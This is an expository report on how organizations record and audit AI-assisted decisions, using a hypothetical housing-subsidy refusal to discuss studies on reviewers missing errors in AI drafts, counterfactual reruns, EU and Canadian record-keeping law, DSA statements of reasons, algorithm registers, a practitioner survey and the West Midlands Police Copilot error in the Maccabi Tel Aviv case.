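Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by the medical reference service Epocrates, the physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe. All but one physician sent at least one erroneous reply, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics.

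Judging by these figures, an edit is not proof that somebody checked the draft. Epocrates also reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. If that range applies to each erroneous draft, as seems likely, seven to nine physicians sent each one unedited, and another four to eight edited it without properly correcting the error. The housing officer who rewrote one sentence of the summary and left out the fall in income would fit this pattern.

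The physicians were in a simulation, where they may have taken less care than with real patients. They also had a draft for every message. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed audit logs from a New York health system and found that 75 healthcare professionals used AI drafts only 19.4 percent of the time. Clinicians who ignore most drafts may also reject many of the bad ones, so we can't infer from the simulation how often errors reach patients.

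Review time is no better a measure. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked court files against legal requirements, with and without an AI assistant that pointed them to passages in the documents. With the assistant, they were 24 to 34 percent faster, depending on the requirement, and more accurate. A shorter review can therefore be better if the software directs the reviewer to the right passages. The manager's forty-second review looks bad mainly because the manager didn't open the file. Forty seconds might have been enough if the recent payslips had been on the screen beside the letter.

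*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which business briefs contained a wrong figure that could be caught by checking the source material. Reviewers corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a source line that exposed the error. In the 16 cases where the error got through, the reviewer had never looked at such a line. These numbers are small, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, but the results suggest that an office would learn more from logging which documents a manager opened than from timing the approval.

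*Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for deciding when an office whose drafts are mostly good can safely stop reviewing them. Suppose a fraction *q* of summaries contain a serious error. The chance that *n* independent checks all find nothing is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5 percent when *n* is 3/*q*. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one summary in 100 omits something important, the office would have to check about 300 and find no such omission. The checks also need to be careful, since 300 approvals of forty seconds each would prove very little.

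AI advice can also make people less willing to say "I don't know", the answer that would have helped the tenant. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered questions and could decline to judge. When AI advice was available, the share of questions on which they declined fell by about 16 percentage points and the share they answered correctly fell by about 18 points, yet their confidence rose sharply. Rewarding accuracy reduced the rise in confidence somewhat but made no detectable difference to the loss of accuracy. In the housing office, saying "I don't know" means asking the tenant for more papers, and a high-confidence score might make a manager less likely to ask.

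Requiring people to write down their reasons seems to help them reject bad AI suggestions. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had university students draft a data analysis proposal and gave each student eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four of the suggestions were deliberately bad, such as one that cited an invented theory with fictitious references. The main comparison covered 129 students, randomly assigned to accept or reject the suggestions with or without justifying each decision in writing. Students who did not have to justify their decisions accepted 65 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 41 percent among those who did. Acceptance of the sound suggestions did not fall (81 percent without justifications and 86 percent with them).

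The justifications were often superficial. A box for reasons can therefore improve decisions even if what people write is a poor record of their thinking. This is a good argument for having the manager write a sentence before refusing a subsidy, but an auditor shouldn't assume that sentence gives the real reason for the refusal. Two in five bad suggestions still got through, and managers who handle dozens of letters a day might well start pasting the same sentence each time.

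### Records of the governing rule

Organizations also keep records of which rules and facts a decision rested on. *Correct Is Not Governed* tests MATRIX, software that keeps such records for AI agents. When a model proposes actions, MATRIX records the policies and facts behind them, checks the evidence that each task is finished, and tracks which tasks depend on which policy. Salas, who built MATRIX, compared workflows with and without these records.

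In one comparison, a small language model handled five invented cases, three times each, with access to 13 policies and other documents. An ordinary system that retrieved documents and then acted chose the expected action in all 15 runs, as did two versions of the workflow with MATRIX. But in six runs, the ordinary system cited documents that did not govern the case, such as a research note with no authority. The MATRIX version that always ran its policy check made two such errors, and the version that ran it only when the model signaled a need made none. Both versions called the model more often than the ordinary system did, which may explain part of the improvement.

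Another comparison tested what happens when a policy changes. An agent had completed six tasks for taking on a new supplier when a revised privacy policy changed the evidence needed for one of them. MATRIX used its record of dependencies to repeat only that task. The ordinary workflow had no such record, so it repeated all six as a precaution. Over three runs, MATRIX repeated three tasks in total and the ordinary workflow repeated 18, and both ended with everything up to date. If the income limit changed in April, a housing office with similar records could find the pending applications that relied on the old limit without reopening every case.

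Salas also tested a rule that stops a decision if a required type of document is missing. In 12 runs with incomplete files, the model never suggested referring the case to someone else on its own, but the rule forced it to do so every time. In 120 runs with complete files, the rule raised no false alarms, but Salas had written both the rule and the files used in all these runs.

Salas then tested such a rule on 30 synthetic files produced separately from it. The rule blocked all 23 incomplete files, but also all seven complete ones, so its accuracy was 77 percent only because most of the files were incomplete. After a repair, it still blocked 17 of 20 complete files in a larger set. Even this test was fairly artificial, because the reviewers who judged completeness were AI models working in separate roles, not human experts. A housing office could make the same kind of mistake if it required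 three payslips and blocked self-employed tenants who had sent accounts instead.

All of this evidence comes from small, artificial test cases, most of which Salas designed. The policy change is a single case repeated three times, so the sixfold saving is an illustration, not an estimate for real offices. Salas acknowledges this and calls for a test on a task designed by other people.

Salas scored citations against a list of the documents that *should* have governed each case, so a correct citation shows only that the model named the right policy. The agent might have taken the same action without that policy in its files. Testing this would require removing the policy and running the agent again.

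### Rerunning the decision without the AI output

The hint experiments work because researchers can compare answers to the same question with and without the hint. The record of a real decision normally contains only one version, so it can show that the drafting step used the summary but not that the summary influenced the letter. The direct test is to rerun that step with the summary removed or changed and everything else held fixed.

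Suppose a language model drafts the housing office's letters and chooses whether to refuse the subsidy, grant it or ask for more documents. It receives the officer's edited summary and a score that the scoring tool calculates from that summary. Because the model may answer differently each time, the office runs each version 100 times. These results are invented.

| Summary | Score | Refusals in 100 runs |
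|---|---|---|
| Original, without the fall in income | Original | 92 |
| Original, without the fall in income | Removed | 88 |
| Corrected, with the fall in income | Original | 60 |
| Corrected, with the fall in income | Recalculated from the corrected summary | 15 |

Correcting the omission in the summary and letting the correction carry through to the score reduces refusals from 92 to 15, a drop of 77 percentage points with a margin of error of about 9 points. This is strong evidence that the omission led to this tenant's draft refusal, although the model would sometimes have refused even with a correct summary.

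The table also shows that removing only the score could have misled the office. Refusals would have dropped from 92 to 88, which is within the range of chance, so the office might have concluded that the score didn't matter. But when the summary is correct, keeping the old score raises refusals from 15 to 60. The faulty summary hid this effect because it was usually enough to cause a refusal by itself. To find the effect, the office has to vary both the summary and the score, and it needs a dependency record to know that a new summary requires a new score.

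The choice of replacement also determines what the experiment tests. Correcting the summary tests the effect of the omission, while replacing it with the whole file tests the effect of summarizing at all. Deleting the summary without replacing it would be a poor test, because a model with almost no information might refuse or ask for more papers for that reason alone.

Reruns suit models because a model can start again from exactly the same state with no memory of the first attempt. A manager can't do this, because by the time of the complaint, the manager remembers the case, knows that it went wrong and probably knows why somebody is asking. Simply asking what the manager would have done with a correct summary may not give a reliable answer, since the choice-blindness experiments show that people can sincerely explain choices they never made.

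*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes two ways to measure how often people accept AI advice, neither of which requires rerunning a person's decision. Researchers can ask for an initial decision, reveal the advice and see who changes their mind, or they can compare people who receive the advice with a similar group who do not. Suppose 40 percent of managers refuse an application without seeing a score that favors refusal, so 60 percent disagree with the score. If 70 percent of a similar group refuse after seeing it, the score has raised refusals by 30 of a possible 60 percentage points, an acceptance rate of half.

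That figure describes managers in general, so it can't show whether this manager would have approved the refusal anyway. Asking every manager for a decision before showing the score would give evidence about individual cases, and the office could record the decisions made before and after seeing it. But this would take longer, and managers who had already decided might be less willing to change their minds even when the score was right. An office could first try it on closed cases, where no tenant would be affected.

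Rerunning the model steps may not be possible on the original model, because providers retire models. A rerun on the successor shows only what the successor would do with the tenant's file. If it grants the subsidy, the reason could be the corrected summary, or the new model may be more likely to grant subsidies in general. Running both the original and the corrected summary on the new model would show how the omission affects that model, but the old model, which produced the tenant's refusal, may have responded differently.

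The model named in the settings may not be the one that answered. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5 in the company's own apps, the software sent the prompt to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. An office that saved only the answer and the name of the model it requested could rerun the wrong model without realizing it.

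An office can keep a copy of an open-weight model with the exact prompt, documents and settings, but it has to run the comparisons on a closed model while the provider still offers that version. The tenant was refused in March and might not complain until June. Each month, the office could rerun a random sample of decisions with and without the AI output and save the results. This would at least show how much the summaries and scores were influencing its letters at the time.

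## Record-keeping duties, published records and practitioner surveys

The law does not require a housing office to rerun a sample of its decisions every month. Lawmakers have mostly imposed two other duties. A duty to log events requires software to keep a record of what it did, mainly for regulators and engineers. A duty to give reasons requires an organization to tell the affected person why it made the decision. An office can fulfil one duty without the other. For example, it could keep a complete log of its scoring tool's runs without explaining the decision to the tenant, or send the tenant a clear letter without recording enough for an engineer to find a fault.

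### What the law requires

| Provision | Main requirement | Kind of duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems can log events automatically | Logging | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can oversee high-risk systems | Oversight | Same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organizations that use these systems keep the logs and inform people | Logging and notice | Same dates |
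| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organizations explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision | Reasons | 2 August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is unclear |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Organizations explain fully automated decisions and let people contest them | Reasons and review | May 2018 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Hosting services give reasons when they restrict content or accounts | Reasons | February 2024 for most services |
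| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Financial firms document their models | Documentation | 1 May 2027 |

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These systems are either for uses listed in the Act, such as employment, education and access to essential services, or are regulated products or their safety components. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set the current start dates for these duties, partly because technical standards were late. A tool that scores applicants for a public benefit would probably count as high-risk. The summarizer's status is less certain, because the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work.

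Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to finding risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article lists minimum contents for logs only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. These contents include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for a tool that scores applicants for rent subsidies, so the tool's log might comply without identifying the manager.

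Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. According to Zhao, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations and remain aware of automation bias. Article 14 does not require evidence that an overseer used this understanding in a particular case, such as during the manager's forty seconds.

Under Article 26, organizations that use high-risk systems must inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions and tell workers when they use such a system in the workplace. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. If a tenant was refused in March and complained in June, the organization should still have the logs. By the time a court heard the case a year later, the organization might have lawfully deleted them.

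Public bodies with older systems may have longer to comply. If a system was on the market before the start date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A housing office that bought its scoring tool in 2026 could therefore have nearly four years before the logging duty applies.

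Article 86 comes closest to what the tenant wants. It lets a person affected by an organization's decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies if the organization based the decision on a listed high-risk system's output, and if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

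Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86, so it began to apply on 2 August 2026, the date that the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives for the Act's general application. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems refers to the whole Act. A tenant who invoked Article 86 today could face a dispute over whether the article covers the scoring tool.

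Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, the people affected can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

The EU's Court of Justice clarified that entitlement in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex mathematical formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that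 claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

To give the tenant that kind of explanation, the office would have to rerun the score with the lower income, using the original input and the same version of the tool. A duty to give reasons can therefore create a practical need for technical records even where no article requires them.

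The manager's approval complicates the tenant's claim, because Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. The tenant could argue that the manager did little more than confirm the score. Article 86 does not require full automation, so it could apply even if a court treated the approval as a human decision. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, Article 86 can be useful even if the GDPR already provides a right to explanation. It probably adds most when a human is involved in the decision.

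Some duties to give reasons are not specific to AI. Brandes cites an Australian statute that applies when another law requires a public body to give reasons. The body must set out its findings on material questions of fact and refer to the evidence for them. Under such a rule, the housing office would have to state what it believed the tenant's income was and which papers it relied on. The tenant could then see that the recent payslips were missing.

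*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, concerns records about models rather than individual decisions. It covers banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies. Under the guideline, a firm keeps an inventory with key information about its models and manages each one from design to decommissioning. An appendix sets minimum documentation, according to *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions imposes risk management requirements*, a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. OSFI applies the guideline in proportion to a firm's size, complexity and risk. Such documentation could show that nobody had tested a scoring model on people with changing incomes, but it would not record how any one customer came to be refused.

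### Statements of reasons from online platforms

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act is the most detailed of these duties to give reasons. When a hosting service removes a post or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons covering what it restricted, the facts it relied on, whether it used automation, which law or contract term applied and why, and how to seek redress. Online platforms also send a version of each statement, without personal data, to the European Commission's public DSA Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023. On 16 November 2026 it listed more than 4.7 billion statements.

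Brandes tested the database's format, which has 35 fields, against the ten questions that a decision record should answer. Brandes matched each field to a question and counted a question as fully covered if it had a dedicated field, even if that field was only a box for free text. The format covers four questions fully, two partly and four not at all.

This result depends on judgment. Brandes corrected three grades, two before grading any real statements and one afterwards. Without those corrections, the counts would have been two, three and five. The corrections made the grading more consistent with how Brandes treats the Disposition Record Kernel, but they also show that another careful reader could arrive at different counts.

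A format shows only what platforms *could* report, so Brandes also examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms. The method was as follows:

1. A program put the 396 platforms listed in the database in random order.
2. For each in turn, Brandes took the first statement listed for 2 November 2026 and skipped platforms that had none, until there were 25. This meant trying 54 platforms.
3. Because of database errors, two of the 25 statements came from later dates in November.
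4. A language model graded how well each statement answered each question, and revised its grades after a separate AI agent reviewed them.
5. Brandes checked the grades. No other person graded the statements independently.

| Question | Database format | Statements that answer fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did somebody assert, and who? | Partly | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | Not at all | 0 | 1 | 24 |
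| What material did the decision rest on? | Fully | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Who or what decided? | Fully | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Fully | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | Fully | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| What does the status not establish? | Partly | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| What must stay true for the status to hold? | Not at all | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Can anyone repeat the decision? | Not at all | 0 | 0 | 25 |
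| On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | Not at all | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The format has a field for explaining why the content broke the rule, and Brandes had predicted that most statements would fill it in fully. As the row about the rule shows, 18 of the 25 had no free text explaining this. Most of these 18 only restated the rule or the category, described the process, or named no rule.

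The other seven depend on how strictly one reads them. One platform had rejected a photograph for a "Photo Quality Issue". This is narrower than the general ground for the restriction, so it earned full marks under the rule Brandes wrote beforehand, though it doesn't specify whether the picture was blurred, dark or too small. After reading 13 statements, but before recording any grades, Brandes adopted a stricter standard that required a fact about the particular item. Only one statement met it, by naming two permissions that a browser extension requested but didn't use. Brandes reports both sets of grades and treats the original rule as the main one, which is right because the stricter standard came after some of the data.

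A simple keyword search, used to check four of the questions, agreed with the grades in 93 of 95 cases. It did not cover the questions on which the two standards differ, so it supports neither the count of seven nor the count of one.

Some statements contained entries that were wrong or empty. One platform explained that it didn't know when the content had been posted, so it entered the date of the decision so that it could upload the statement. Another filled the required facts field with "VIDE", French for "empty". A third listed five possible reasons for a restriction. Its keyword field indicated that the content was not in German, but its language field identified the content as German. A program that checks only whether required fields are filled would have accepted all three.

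The public database has no field for how to challenge a decision, but the law requires platforms to give that information to the affected user, so the omission is less serious than it looks. Brandes did not examine the statements that users received. A housing office could likewise put the right of appeal in its letter to the tenant and leave it out of a public summary.

The sample is also small. If 18 of 25 randomly chosen statements lack an explanation, the true share could plausibly be between about 52 and 86 percent. If none of the 25 lack one, the true share could still be as high as about 11 percent. Brandes took one statement per platform, so a national marketplace counts as much as a service that submits millions. The figures therefore describe the variety of platforms better than the billions of statements.

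### Larger studies of the same database

In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analyzed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that the platforms only partly followed the database's structure, and that the structure did not fully suit what platforms needed to report. A notable fraction of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies.

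Where a platform's database records disagree with its transparency reports, at least one is wrong or the two count different things. Agreement would not have proved that either was true, because each platform wrote both.

*Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical study, found some gains in transparency but continuing problems with compliance. It attributed the problems to a database structure that leaves platforms a lot of discretion. Two platforms can fill in the same fields differently, so differences between their totals may reflect their reporting habits.

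These studies cover hundreds of millions of records, while Brandes read 25 closely. A large study can find conflicting dates or an implausible share of automated decisions. It is less suited to finding a fluent explanation that would fit any removed post, because someone has to read the explanation to notice the problem. Neither approach can establish whether a platform removed a post for the reason it gave.

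### Public registers of government algorithms

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. A register entry describes a system, such as the housing office's scoring tool, but not the decisions made with it. A tenant would need to know whether the tool is in the register before asking whether its description is accurate.

For *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked government organizations which AI systems they were using or trying out, and 70 organizations reported 433 systems in total. Only about 5 percent of these were in the public register, and the organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

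The auditors could get this result because they had the Court's list to compare with the register. That list was based on the organizations' own answers, so an organization that forgot a system, or didn't regard it as AI, would have left it off both the list and the register. The true share of systems in the register could therefore have been even lower than 5 percent. A missing entry was not necessarily a breach, because the list included experiments and no general law yet required organizations to register their systems.

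The United Kingdom made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the government had published only 33 records by January 2025. That number seems low for a central government, but without a separate count of the tools in use, we can't tell what share of them the records cover. Both countries have added entries since, so these figures describe the registers' early years.

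A housing office could check its own entry fairly easily by comparing the register with its purchasing records. Every tool it pays for should appear in both. This check would miss free tools and any that staff use on their own initiative.

### A survey of 100 practitioners

Published records show little about how people inside an organization produced them. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. The researchers recruited 400 working professionals with software development experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They used a short questionnaire to find those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems, then invited these people to the full survey until 100 had responded. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years'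 experience or less.

| Finding | Respondents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Their organization records information about the system automatically | 87 |
| It also keeps some records by hand | 47 |
| Record-keeping changed the organization | 58 |
| That change was positive | 50 |
| Employees changed their behavior after record-keeping began | 22 |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23 |
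| The organization has to record things it would prefer not to | 16 |
| The organization fails to record things that it should, or would like to | 15 |
| The organization had found problems in its records | 16 |

Organizations kept records mostly for their own use. When asked to choose one or more purposes, 74 respondents chose monitoring or improving the system's performance, and 31 chose legal and regulatory compliance. Records made for engineers may not be useful to other people. An office that logs only response times and crashes could truthfully report that it records its system automatically, yet have no records that explain a decision to the tenant.

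Only 15 respondents thought that their organization was failing to record something. Most records may be adequate, but respondents may also be unaware of questions that nobody has asked yet. Only 11 said that anyone outside their organization had ever queried or challenged its records. Large banks have also rated their own data more highly than their supervisors did.

The positive changes respondents reported included better compliance and efficiency, and one said that employees had become more serious about documenting relevant things. These are perceptions, and the survey contains no comparison with similar organizations that did not introduce record-keeping. An employee who sees fewer errors after a new logging system arrives may credit the system when better training was the cause.

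The 23 respondents said that employees had tried to push back against record-keeping or evade it, so the figure covers open objection as well as evasion. It doesn't show how many employees did either, because one respondent may have been thinking of a single colleague and another of a whole department.

One respondent gave the most serious account, describing people "performing mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" and then changing it back after the audit. KPIs, or key performance indicators, are targets for measuring staff and departments. An auditor who looked only at the records on the day of the audit would have seen consistent figures that met the targets.

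An outside checkpoint taken before the audit could have exposed this. One first taken on the day of the audit would have preserved the false figures, and neither would have helped if staff had entered convenient figures from the beginning.

One person's report of such behavior gives auditors something specific to look for, but it doesn't show how common the behavior is. The percentages don't show this either, because the respondents were volunteers on a research website, not a random sample of organizations. People from large, secretive or poorly run organizations may be underrepresented, and a bigger sample recruited in the same way would have the same problem.

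### How recording changes the work

Chappidi and colleagues explain these effects with the idea of *accountability capture*, which builds on a 1993 theory by Agre. Agre argued that tracking work by computer changes the work, because organizations first rearrange it into units that a computer can track, and people then adjust to the tracking. Accountability capture is the same process when its purpose is to produce records for people who may demand an account.

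Agre divided the process into five phases. A housing office that wanted proof of careful reviews might go through them like this:

| Phase | What the housing office does |
|---|---|
| Analysis | It studies how managers review letters and picks out steps such as opening the file and reading the summary |
| Articulation | It defines a proper review as opening the file, then the letter, then pressing "approve" |
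| Imposition | It blocks the approve button until the manager has opened the file |
| Instrumentation | It logs every opening and approval, and managers begin to work with the log in mind |
| Elaboration | It analyzes the logs, finds managers who open files for two seconds, and sets a minimum time |

By the end, the log might record that every manager opened every file for at least a minute, though only some of them would be reading. Before the change, an opened file was decent evidence of a review because managers had no other reason to open one. It became weaker evidence once the office required them to open the files.

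Chappidi and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. When companies began tracking office attendance through entry-card taps, some employees tapped in and left soon afterwards, a practice known as "coffee badging". Amazon responded by defining an office visit as lasting at least two hours. To counter the evasion this way, it needed to record when people left as well as when they arrived.

The theory is a useful warning for designers of records, but the survey doesn't test it. Chappidi and colleagues sorted the answers under Agre's five phases, and almost any answer about record-keeping would fit one of them. A test would need a prediction that could fail. For example, an office could secretly log how often managers opened files for a month, then announce that it would judge them by that number, and see whether openings rose while the number of errors they caught stayed the same. The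 secret logging would raise legal and ethical problems.

Recording provenance can also improve the work itself. Some managers would notice a payslip because the screen required them to open the file. Similarly, students accepted fewer bad AI suggestions when they had to justify their decisions.

### The privacy cost

Records of decisions also contain information about the people who make them. In the survey, 47 respondents said that their organization used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Some reported better work, while others described colleagues who became less active, or depressed and less focused. One respondent mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

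The housing manager's forty seconds could easily become a performance figure. A supervisor might praise the manager for speed or punish them for carelessness. Either way, managers who learned that the approval log affects their careers would have a reason to shape what it records. If the office wants the log to help tenants, it should probably keep individual review times out of routine staff appraisals and open them only when somebody investigates a complaint. Chappidi and colleagues similarly suggest policies restricting the use of such records for surveillance.

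The records also contain information about other people. Forty-one respondents said their organization recorded information about users, and 29 said it recorded information about employees of other organizations. Only 18 were concerned about possible reuse of the data. A file of prompts collected to investigate faulty summaries would contain tenants' incomes, illnesses and family circumstances, which a debt collector or marketing department might want to use.

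Data protection law limits this kind of collection. Organizations should collect personal data for specific purposes, keep no more of it than they need, and delete it when they no longer need it. One respondent believed that the GDPR and other rules "require endless retention of business activity records". Some laws do set long retention periods for certain business records, but the GDPR requires nearly the opposite. Misunderstandings like this can lead an organization to keep everything and consider itself compliant.

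Deleting data can also make it harder to assess whether a system is fair. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British case about police use of facial recognition where this happened. For privacy reasons, the system deleted the images of people it had not recognized. To compare error rates between groups, an assessor has to know whom the system scanned and not just whom it matched.

A housing office faces the same conflict if it deletes the files of tenants whose subsidy applications succeeded. An auditor could then examine the refusals but could not tell whether similar tenants had received the subsidy. The office could keep a random sample of the approved applications under restricted access and delete the rest. The sample would allow a comparison while putting fewer tenants' information at risk.

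### Employees who hide their use of AI

Careful logging of the office's own summarizer also misses any AI that staff use without telling anyone. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Of the employees they asked, 57 percent said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

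Other surveys give lower figures. In Ivanti's *2025 Technology at Work Report*, about a third of the workers who used generative AI said they kept it secret from their employer. Ivanti sells IT management software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem of tools that employers don't know about. Its figure does not necessarily conflict with the Melbourne survey's, because a worker who once failed to mention that a chatbot had polished an email could count in the Melbourne survey without generally keeping their AI use secret.

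The two figures make it unsafe to assume that text without an AI log is a person's own work. Neither measures how many documents are affected or how much of each came from a model, so they can't support an estimate that, say, half of all decision records misstate who wrote them. If the housing officer pasted the tenant's file into a private chatbot, the tenant's information would also have gone to a company the office has no contract with.

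Asking people directly about something they hide probably produces an underestimate, even in an anonymous survey. Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. Suppose a large employer randomly divides 2,000 staff into two equal groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I work from home at least once a week". The second sees the same four and a fifth, "I have presented AI-written work as my own". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them, so nobody directly admits to the fifth.

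If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second's is 2.4, the difference of 0.5 suggests that about half the staff have presented AI-written work as their own. If only 35 percent admit it when the employer asks directly, the gap of 15 percentage points is an estimate of the share who still conceal it. The estimate is rough because, with 2,000 people, the margin of error is around 9 percentage points either way if individual answers typically differ from the average by about one statement.

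A housing office with 30 staff is too small for this method, which in any case would not identify which case notes a chatbot had written. The office might learn more by giving staff an approved tool that logs their prompts and promising not to punish anyone who admits using another. Staff who fear for their jobs might still hide their use of private chatbots, so a fall in admitted use might not reflect a fall in actual use.

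## Inquiries that had to reconstruct a decision

An inquiry can sometimes establish what happened in a particular decision, because investigators may be able to demand emails and question witnesses. A survey can't do this, though it can estimate how many employees hide their use of AI. When investigators find a problem with the records, it matters whether nobody recorded the fact, somebody threw the record away, the record never reached the people who needed it, or everyone could read the record but it was false.

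### A football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group run by Birmingham City Council advised the football club Aston Villa to give no tickets to visiting supporters for its match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group relied heavily on West Midlands Police, who favored the ban. After public criticism, the group scheduled a fresh review for 24 October, and its chair asked the police to put their evidence in writing.

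Their written report stated that Maccabi's last UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told a House of Commons committee that the club's last UK match was against Chelsea and that he had attended it.

Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, told the same committee in a letter that the error came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. British police call the commander in charge of strategy "gold" and the one in charge of tactics "silver".

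| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | The force's intelligence manager searches with Copilot and emails the results to the silver commander, who notes them in the operational plan |
| 17 September | The manager briefs the results to the first meeting led by the gold commander |
| 16 October | The advisory group decides on the ban |
| 24 October | The group receives the written report, which includes the false match |
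| 1 December | Guildford tells MPs that the error came from "social media scraping" and denies that it came from an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs "We do not use AI" and blames one officer's Google search |
| 9 January | Guildford learns about the Copilot search |
| 12 January | Guildford corrects the evidence in a letter to the committee |
| 14 January | The police inspectorate publishes its finding that an interviewee had attributed the match to Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination" |

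So the search results were in an email and a plan from the first day. Guildford did not say whether the email named Copilot as the source. If it didn't, the record of the claim's origin was lost at the first step, and every later copy looked like ordinary police research.

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that staff had disclosed the use of AI internally by 6 January, but that nobody had told Chief Constable Guildford before the hearing that day. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, but criticized him for failing to find out. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorized. The Google explanation was incomplete rather than invented, since an officer had also run a Google search.

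### Whether the invented match mattered

The dates don't fit the conclusion that a hallucination caused the ban, because the group chose the ban eight days before it received the written report. The chief inspector of constabulary reviewed recordings of the meetings, and Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that the oral briefing on 16 October contained none of the report's inaccuracies. Karen Bradley, who chairs the committee, had come close to that conclusion in the Commons when she called the match one of the reasons for the ban, according to Hansard (2026).

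The match could still have influenced the commanders who recommended the ban. Cooke thought they would have had the inaccuracies in mind. But they had heard about the match by 17 September and went on planning to admit the visiting supporters, so it can hardly have been decisive. Guildford told MPs that it had no material effect on the report. No document can show how much weight the commanders gave it.

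A video meeting on 1 October changed the force's plan. In it, a chief inspector asked Dutch commanders about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the meeting or took formal minutes. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the chief inspector said he had made notes by hand, briefed his commanders and later put the notes into an email. He sent the email on 9 October, and the force did not keep the handwritten notes.

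On the same day, the chair of the advisory group asked the police for a clearer rationale. This may be a coincidence, but readers can no longer compare the email with notes made before anyone had asked for better reasons.

The written report stated that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers over several days, but the force's own records put the figure from the Dutch briefing at about 2,000. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford said that 5,000 was the silver commander's professional estimate for the whole operation. The handwritten notes might at least have shown what the chief inspector heard. If the figure was an estimate, a note beside it reading "our estimate" would have been more useful.

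AI may have contributed more through the claims about Amsterdam than through the West Ham match. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. It also understood that an AI search had supplied some of the information in the gold commander's letter of 10 October, which the group received before it decided. The force had attributed its account of Amsterdam largely to the Dutch police. Some sentences could therefore have come from the Dutch police or from AI, and outsiders can't tell which because the evidence is confidential.

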